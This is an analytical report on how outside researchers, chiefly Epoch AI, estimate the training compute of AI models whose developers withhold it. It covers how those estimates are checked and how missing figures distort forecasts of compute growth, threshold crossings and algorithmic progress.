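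How much these terms restrict evaluators depends on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Compute allocation is a good example. If a company said that AI systems were doing most of its research, both readers and competitors would want to know how much compute those systems used.

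One reasonable approach is to treat methods and quantities differently. An evaluator should normally leave out training methods, because rivals could copy them. If the evaluator published the share of compute used for autonomous research, a rival would still have to work out what the research was. Quantities can have commercial value too, as the earlier comparison of models by compute showed, but a company asking to hide one should have to explain what harm publishing it would do. California's rule for published safety documents is a partial model, because it lets readers see that something is missing and why.

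The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outside reviewers can also be under pressure without a formal veto. Reuters reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed nonpublic information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings and said that their other edits removed nothing important to the conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

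A compute auditor would face the same pressure if the company had chosen it and could refuse to invite it back. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure, as would letting a regulator assign the auditor. ARI proposes this kind of assignment for some safety examinations once there are enough qualified firms.

To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators have considered barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This safeguard would make compute audits less useful, because no single auditor would see whether two companies counted the same work in the same way. A regulator that received both sets of records could make the comparison, and it could publish the counting definitions even if it kept the figures confidential.

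## How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Regulators keep the compute figures they receive confidential, so the public has to rely mostly on outside estimates. Epoch AI publishes the largest collection. Its researchers first look for a total in the developer's documents. If there isn't one, they try to count the operations from the model's size and training data. If they can't, they work from the chips and the training time, or infer the total from the model's test scores.

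### Size, chips and money

Counting operations works well for older research, where papers describe the model in detail but often omit the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Adding up the arithmetic in each layer gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process one token. Epoch AI triples this to include the work of adjusting the parameters. The developers trained the model on 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

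The usual shortcut, six times parameters times tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the same model. This estimate is too high because 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic. The shortcut is more accurate for large models, where such tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from chip time, which usually requires a guess about utilization. OpenAI disclosed that training its 2020 model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, but it didn't disclose the number format or the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50%, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

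When chip-hours are undisclosed, outsiders can estimate compute from the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its known training cost and a cloud provider's rental prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. That cost is compatible with anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the recorded figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵ is close to the geometric mean of those two bounds.

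Some estimates depend on other estimates. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's total. Epoch AI estimates that total at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵, the total Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. The adjustment is reasonable, but it moves Inflection-2.5 from below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to exactly on it.

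### Test scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating their scores to their training compute. It uses each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median of these estimates.

A simple curve of this kind has the form:

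score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

Any benchmark becomes a poor guide to training compute once models get nearly everything right. Suppose scores follow a logistic curve in log₁₀ C, where C is training compute in FLOP, m sets the middle of the curve and k sets its steepness. With invented values of k = 2 and m = 25, a score of 50% implies 10²⁵ FLOP, and 52% implies about 10% more. But 95% implies 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 97% implies 5.5 × 10²⁶, so the same two-point difference raises the estimate by more than 80%.

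A second problem is that better training methods give newer models higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI therefore compared undisclosed models only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because further improvements in methods would have made the estimate too high.

Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they use extra computation while answering and their scores may relate differently to training compute. It could say only that these models had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, judging by the models they seemed to build on and the chips their developers had. This is a serious gap because most leading models are now reasoning models.

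### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its records by how far the true value could plausibly lie from the recorded one. Each grade's range is a 90% interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its range if the grades are accurate.

| Grade | Range in each direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Chips and time reported, utilization assumed to be 30–50% |
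| Likely | Factor of 10 | MedBERT: one week on one chip, with arithmetic details missing that could change the total fourfold |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | GPT-4: secondhand reports of the hardware and duration |

A factor of 3 in each direction allows a ninefold difference between the lowest and highest plausible values, and a factor of 31 allows a difference of nearly a thousandfold. Taken literally, the bottom grade means GPT-4's compute could be as low as 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, only about twice GPT-3's. Few people would defend a figure that low, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives the same GPT-4 estimate the middle of its three grades. The grades are best read as broad categories. A model's grade also reflects whichever is most uncertain of its recorded compute, size and training data, so a poor grade does not always mean a poor compute estimate.

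### GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how quickly uncertainty accumulates in these estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI put more effort into post-training a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because it faced pressure from competitors and had too little time to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. This argument ranks the two models by training compute but doesn't give a total for GPT-5. An illustrative total requires one assumption about pre-training and another about reinforcement learning.

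GPT-4o is a reasonable comparison for GPT-5's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and imputing the figure from benchmark scores gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5's base model could have been larger or smaller.

Estimates of reinforcement learning compute have to span a very wide range. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have risen from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% by January 2025 and 100% by May. A range of 10 to 200% of pre-training compute for GPT-5 allows for growth that started slowly or sped up late. The geometric midpoint is about 45%.

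| Pre-training | Total with RL at 10% | Total with RL at 45% | Total with RL at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

The central estimate is a little over 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It depends most on the pre-training assumption. Going from the bottom to the top of the pre-training range multiplies the total by five. The range for reinforcement learning (RL) is four times as wide, but raising RL from 10% to 200% of pre-training compute multiplies the total by only 2.7, because the total also includes pre-training compute, which stays the same.

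Every total in the table is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only two are above California's 10²⁶. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident that training passed the EU threshold, but could not tell whether it passed California's. The counting rule might matter even more. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write training text for GPT-5, adding GPT-4.5's own training compute would more than double the central total, even using benchmark imputation's low estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

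Grok 4 is easier to estimate because xAI talked about its training and used a known cluster, Colossus in Memphis. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, or 102 days on 100,000 H100 chips. It then calculated a cost of $490 million in two ways, from rental prices and from the depreciation and power use of purchased chips. Because both calculations used the same estimate of chip-hours, their agreement supports the prices but not that estimate.

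According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, but this is of little use without the Grok 3 figure. If Grok 4's pre-training matched Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, and Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 1% of that amount, Grok 4's total would be 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it took 10%, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher total is still less than twice the lower one, whereas the highest total in the GPT-5 table is almost fourteen times the lowest.

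The chip-hours also don't quite match Epoch AI's headline total of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours come to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the chips would have needed to average 57% of peak to reach that total. Epoch AI regards 30 to 50% as typical, and Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of slow text generation. Perhaps xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. At 30 to 50% utilization in 16-bit, the total would be between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within a factor of 2 of the headline figure. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's statements were often vague.

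### Buildings, power, chip sales and leaks

When a developer says nothing about a model, outsiders can still study the computing hardware it uses. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power capacity of large data centers and follow their construction. For GPT-4.5, it used images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate, and concluded that the training cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It thought the run had lasted 90 to 165 days.

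At 40% utilization, these figures imply that training GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is somewhat too wide because it combines both low values and both high values. Benchmark imputation gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the bottom of the range and a ninth of the top. The model disappointed many observers, so its test scores may have led to an underestimate. The cluster estimate also has a weakness, because OpenAI did not train the model in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models trained across several clusters.

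Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other equipment, and about 2,090 watts for each GB200, a newer Nvidia chip that has the computing capacity of 2.53 H100s. A 100-megawatt site could hold 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the capacity of 121,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's mix by assuming that the company's purchases follow the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year, after a delay for installation. OpenAI disclosed a total of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which this method converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

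The evidence for Anthropic's capacity is weaker. Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, written for investors, that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI also had an interest in how its investors saw the competition, and Epoch AI widened its error range accordingly.

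Chip sales are an even broader measure, which helps establish how much computing the whole industry could have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. To work out one developer's share, an analyst has to estimate how long the chips took to install, who bought them and who rented them, since Google, for example, rents some of its chips to Anthropic.

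All of this evidence puts an upper limit on the size of a training run, but companies use most of their chips for other things. For example, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute budget of roughly $5 billion would have bought 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Assigning all of it to GPT-4.5 would overshoot the cluster-based range by a factor of 6 to 29. Final training runs took an estimated 9.6% of that budget, and this share covered GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and several reasoning models.

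The 9.6% is uncertain. The spending figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. An outsider also couldn't safely apply the share to another year, because a company can move its chips from experiments to a big final run and back within months.

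### Checking estimates against known figures

Epoch AI tested benchmark imputation by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
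| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

An average error of 2.2 is respectable for a method that ignores everything about the training run, but the method would still have put Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. All four models have published weights. The method may be less accurate on closed models, whose developers may use techniques that nobody else knows.

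A closed model whose developer later published its training compute would provide a better test of outside estimates, but there is no clear example among the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest. Epoch AI imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its test scores, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. That cost is consistent with Epoch's estimate, but also with almost any other total between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

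Estimates of company-wide capacity and spending have been tested somewhat more rigorously. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in two ways, from the power OpenAI disclosed and from its reported cloud spending. The spending method gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, 6% below the power-based figure. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000 compared with 384,000 from the power method, which is 32% too high if the power-based figure is right. Epoch AI made both estimates after OpenAI's disclosure, so this was not a blind test.

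Outsiders can use Anthropic's prospectus to check a leaked figure for the company's 2025 cloud spending, which press reports put at $6.8 billion. Subtracting the $2.33 billion that the prospectus gives for the first half of the year leaves $4.47 billion for the second. Spending in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so it would have roughly doubled every six months. The leaked figure therefore fits the prospectus very well, though the two may not define computing costs in the same way.

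In the largest related test, *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 open models on the Hugging Face platform. When developers had published too little, it estimated the training compute, converted that into electricity use based on the chips' efficiency, and converted the electricity into emissions using figures for the local power grid. It then compared its estimates with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. After it excluded unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors at both ends, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed value and 82% were within a factor of 3.

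Even with the worst cases excluded, nearly a fifth of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 3. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was only 8% below Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes, but the estimate for Llama 3 70B was 1,010 tonnes, compared with a disclosed 1,900.

This is limited evidence about compute estimates, because an error in the compute can cancel out an error in the power grid's emissions, or add to it. The comparison is also partly circular. Where a developer published chip-hours, Wang and colleagues could start from them, and the developer had probably calculated its own emissions the same way. Most importantly, the 292 models come from developers who chose to disclose something, and the method would have much less information to use for GPT-5 or Claude.

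### The closed models of 2026

As of December 2026, no closed model released during the year appears to have a documented public estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI publishes capability scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, updated on November 24. But in a September summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI very probably had no estimate for the new flagships, though it may have estimated them at less than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

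The usual methods are hard to apply because the developers publish neither the size of these models nor the chip-hours used to train them, and benchmark imputation does not suit models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI has meanwhile put more work into estimating the total computing capacity of companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents capacity estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI, without assigning the chips to particular models.

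The available evidence places GPT-6 Astra's training compute only within a very wide range. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, which on the cluster evidence means at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, and the company may have added more chips before it finished training. The upper figure is about 44 times the lower one. That range would be narrow enough for Epoch AI's middle grade if both figures were reliable, but the lower one rests on a forecast made a year before the model's release, and the upper one assumes that OpenAI used all its chips for training for three months, leaving none to serve customers.

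## What missing figures do to forecasts

Forecasters use training compute to predict when models will reach a given scale and how many will cross a legal threshold, and to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from scale rather than better methods. When developers withhold their figures, forecasters have to rely on estimates, so their predictions are less certain. Missing figures can also bias a trend, make an argument circular, or make a forecast impossible to check.

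### How an error in compute becomes an error in time

Suppose the largest training run today uses C₀ FLOP and the record grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it stands at C₀ × gᵗ, so it reaches a threshold T when

t = ln(T / C₀) / ln g

If the true starting figure is k times the estimate, the crossing comes ln k / ln g years earlier than predicted. If it is 1/k of the estimate, the crossing comes later by the same amount. The error in years does not depend on T, so it is the same for a near threshold and a distant one.

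Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

| Error in the starting figure | Shift at 4× a year | Shift at 5× a year | Shift at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Factor of 10 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Factor of 30 | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |

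The shifts apply in both directions, and the rows roughly match Epoch AI's three confidence grades. If a forecast based on a lowest-grade estimate predicts a crossing in mid-2028, the real date could fall between spring 2026 and summer 2030. With a top-grade estimate, the date shifts by only about eight months, because compute grows so fast.

Fitting a line through many models reduces uncertainty if the errors in their compute estimates are independent. With nine models, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the average level is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, or three months of growth. But errors from a shared assumption, such as the wrong utilization for every cluster, do not cancel.

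Forecasts become even less accurate when they use only the record holder. Suppose ten companies each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders estimate each figure to within a factor of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around 8 × 10²⁶, because it is the one with the largest upward error. A forecast that starts there will be more than seven months early.

### When the largest models are the ones missing

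OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That is a 121-fold increase in a little over four years, or about 3.2 times a year. If you add the outside estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from July 2025, the increase from GPT-3 is about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2 times a year. The largest run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP around May 2027 if growth continued from Llama 3.1 at the lower rate, but would have reached it around January 2026 if growth continued from Grok 4 at the higher rate.

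Two endpoints can only illustrate the problem, since the growth rate depends on which models you choose. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by a factor of 3, the second rate could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.2. Still, there is reason to expect published figures to understate growth, because the companies thought to use the most compute publish the least, and the published record falls further behind as more of the leaders stop publishing. This is non-random missingness, where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself or on who holds it. Collecting more figures from small developers wouldn't correct the growth rate and would make the wrong rate look more precise.

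Known figures show no growth in the largest training run since mid-2025, because Grok 4 was still the largest known run in 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A complete halt is unlikely given how many chips the leading companies have added, but outsiders can't tell how close to the trend they stayed. Epoch AI's growth rate covers the whole period since 2020, so a year with few new estimates would barely change it.

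Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and concluded that the public record could not support the analysis he had planned. He audited 62 models available by August 12, 2026. For each, he checked whether there was a figure for training compute and a task horizon from METR. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. His totals imply this breakdown:

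| Models in the audit | Compute and task horizon | Compute only | Task horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The 19 closed models without a compute figure include every closed release of 2026 in the sample. Costa took most of his compute values from Epoch AI's data, so a missing figure generally means there was no outside estimate either. Only seven models had both figures, and they were close together in time. A line fitted to them would not show whether the improvement came from compute, better methods, training data or extra computation while answering.

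This is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the models partly because they had the records he needed. His counts therefore don't measure disclosure across the industry, though the split between open and closed models fits the company audits. The gap would be easier to close for the 35 open-weight models. Anyone with the tasks and enough computing power could measure their horizons, but would learn little from this about the closed models at the frontier.

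### Compute inferred from test scores

Imputing training compute from benchmark scores fills some of the gaps, but Epoch AI warns analysts to leave these estimates out of studies of how benchmark scores relate to compute. Its database labels the estimation method so users can filter these estimates out.

Suppose an analyst fits a curve relating compute to scores for ten models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute of ten others from their scores. If she plots all twenty, the ten new points fall on or near the curve because she used the curve to place them. The sample has doubled and the fit looks better, but the added points are no evidence that compute predicts scores. If a better method had let one of those ten models reach its score with a tenth of the usual compute, the chart would still show it using the usual amount, and its efficiency would look ordinary.

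An analyst who removes imputed values loses many of the leading closed models of 2024, because Epoch AI imputed the figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Later work can also use imputed figures without labeling them as imputed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, took GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the largest training run of 2024. Their forecast of the number of large models isn't circular, but using it to predict how well those models would score on capability tests would be partly circular, because the GPT-4o figure was itself imputed from test scores.

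### Separating scale from better methods

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so measuring it requires both compute and performance data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites existing estimates that range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. If training compute also grows 5 times a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 9-fold to 27-fold annual increase in compute. After three years, the high forecast would be about 25 times the low one.

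Missing data aren't the only difficulty. An influential 2024 paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used an equation of this form:

L = E + A / (pN)ᵅ + B / (qD)ᵝ

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that more parameters or data cannot remove. A, B, α and β are constants that set how quickly the rest of the error falls. The factors p and q represent how efficiently developers use parameters and data, and the paper assumed that both grow exponentially over time.

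Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that such estimates can be biased if developers choose their compute according to the quality of their methods and outsiders cannot fully observe that quality. For example, a company with an unusually good method might train a much larger model. The estimate would then overstate the effect of size and understate the effect of the method. If companies with good methods instead trained smaller models, the bias would go the other way. Selective disclosure adds to the problem, since companies have most reason to publish when their results look good for the compute they used.

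*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effects of compute, release period and developer on how well models score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, it attributes 80 to 90% of performance to compute. It also estimates that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of that period.

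The frontier result depends heavily on the figure for GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in the last period. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and tokens, but OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4.5, so they must have used an outside estimate. They report that the top model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so their figure for GPT-4.5 must be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's evidence about the training cluster implies a range of 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the paper's figure is about seven times the top of that range.

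With the cluster-based range, the increase is only 140-fold to 670-fold. In their model, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If that number stayed the same, the improvement due to scale would shrink by a quarter to two-fifths. They also find that GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models, which is what you would expect if its compute had been overestimated. Compute may still be the main driver of frontier performance, but their percentages for the frontier are much less certain than they look.

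The same study casts doubt on inferring compute from scores. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical, estimates from a typical curve would be off by a factor of more than 6 for one model in five. Epoch AI's imputation was more accurate in its own tests, probably because it compared models of similar efficiency.

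Forecasters also want to know how much compute it takes to invent better methods, since this affects whether a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates this for published innovations. It leaves out innovations developed inside closed systems and describes its compute figures as a lower bound.

### How many models will cross a threshold

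Regulators need to know how many models their thresholds will cover. Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI, assign part of it to training, and divide that part among models of different sizes using patterns from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

| Forecast | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Range |
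|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 24 | 12–38 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. The forecasts for the end of 2026 agree fairly well, but both use Epoch AI's list of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kumar and Manning left out the 2024 data because they judged it probably incomplete.

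Epoch AI considered whether models without compute figures would distort its forecast. In 2023, it knew the compute of 44 out of 70 notable models. Extending the trends since 2010, it projected that it would know the compute of 140 out of 155 in 2030, and concluded that the missing figures mattered much less than the difference between its scenarios. However, those projections imply that the share of models with known compute will rise from 63% to 90%. Leading developers have been publishing less, as Epoch AI notes, so the share could easily fall.

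Even past counts are uncertain. Epoch AI put 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. In their central forecast, Kumar and Manning expected the same number, 22, to cross the threshold in all of 2025.

Both forecasts did reasonably well in tests on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges included every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years. Epoch AI's method missed by an average of 5 models when predicting two years ahead and 8.5 at five years. Neither test covers 2025 or 2026, when estimates for the leading closed models became much scarcer. If outsiders can identify only five models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 might be far too high, or another 19 models might exist but lack an estimate.

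### Questions that may have no answer

Forecasting platforms must decide in advance what evidence will settle a question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. The consensus in December 2025 was 81% for an American organization and 55% for one from elsewhere, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

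A statement by the developer comes first. If there is none, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate, and they can turn to experts or other research organizations if Epoch AI no longer provides estimates. These rules don't clearly cover what happened in 2026, when Epoch AI was still running its database but apparently had no public figure for the new closed flagship models. A company could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP without disclosing the figure, and the administrators could still be waiting for an estimate after the deadline.

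Participants therefore have to predict both whether someone will train such a model and whether a qualifying figure will appear. If they think the first is 95% likely and the second 85% likely given the first, they should answer 81%. An outsider who sees only the 81% might think they have serious doubts about whether the model will exist.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative also ignores Epoch AI's confidence grades. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the lowest grade would settle the question as "yes", even though its range extends down to 3.5 × 10²⁵. This is a sensible way to avoid arguments, but the answer may then depend on where Epoch AI puts the middle of a very wide range.

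The administrators will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened in September 2025 had already used 10²⁷ FLOP. Some people believe xAI has done a training run of that size, so a late disclosure about Grok 4 could void the question.

A forecasting question can also fail because officials stop collecting information. Metaculus asked in *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order behind the planned reporting system, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

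### Forecasting without compute

A forecaster who cares about what AI can do might reasonably ignore training compute and measure capability directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how far this can go. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in benchmark imputation. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

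The method uses neither compute nor release dates, so a forecaster can apply it even if every developer keeps its compute secret. Its capability scores for leading models rise steadily by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores also track METR's task horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Extending the trend to October 2028, which also requires no compute figures, gives a task horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

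Capability measures can reveal changes that don't appear in compute trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Someone who tracked only the steady growth in training compute would have had little warning of this difference.

Direct measures also have weaknesses. Costa found, based on seven models, that a twofold difference between models on METR's old set of tasks became about a 2.3-fold difference on the revised set. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted as substantive, so a flaw in its tasks could affect much of the evidence.

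The main limitation of extrapolating a capability trend is that it ignores what drives the trend, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge of their simple forecast. Suppose capability has grown as if compute were increasing 15-fold a year. Each year could have brought 5 times as much compute and methods 3 times as efficient, or 3 times as much compute and methods 5 times as efficient. The capability data would look the same. If compute then only doubled each year while methods kept improving at the same rate, combined growth would fall to 6-fold a year in the first case and 10-fold in the second. On a log scale, progress would continue at about two-thirds of its old speed or at 85% of it, and a forecaster could not tell which to expect from the capability trend alone.

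Growth in training compute could well slow when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that developers will have little reason to extend them beyond about nine months. It expects the leading runs to reach that limit around May 2027, though its 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. All else equal, growth in training compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but outsiders would have trouble knowing whether they had without figures for individual runs.

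Spending is a poor substitute for missing training-compute figures because the share of it that goes to final training runs varies. Epoch AI suggests that companies catching up with the leaders might need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that idea, but Z.ai's do not.

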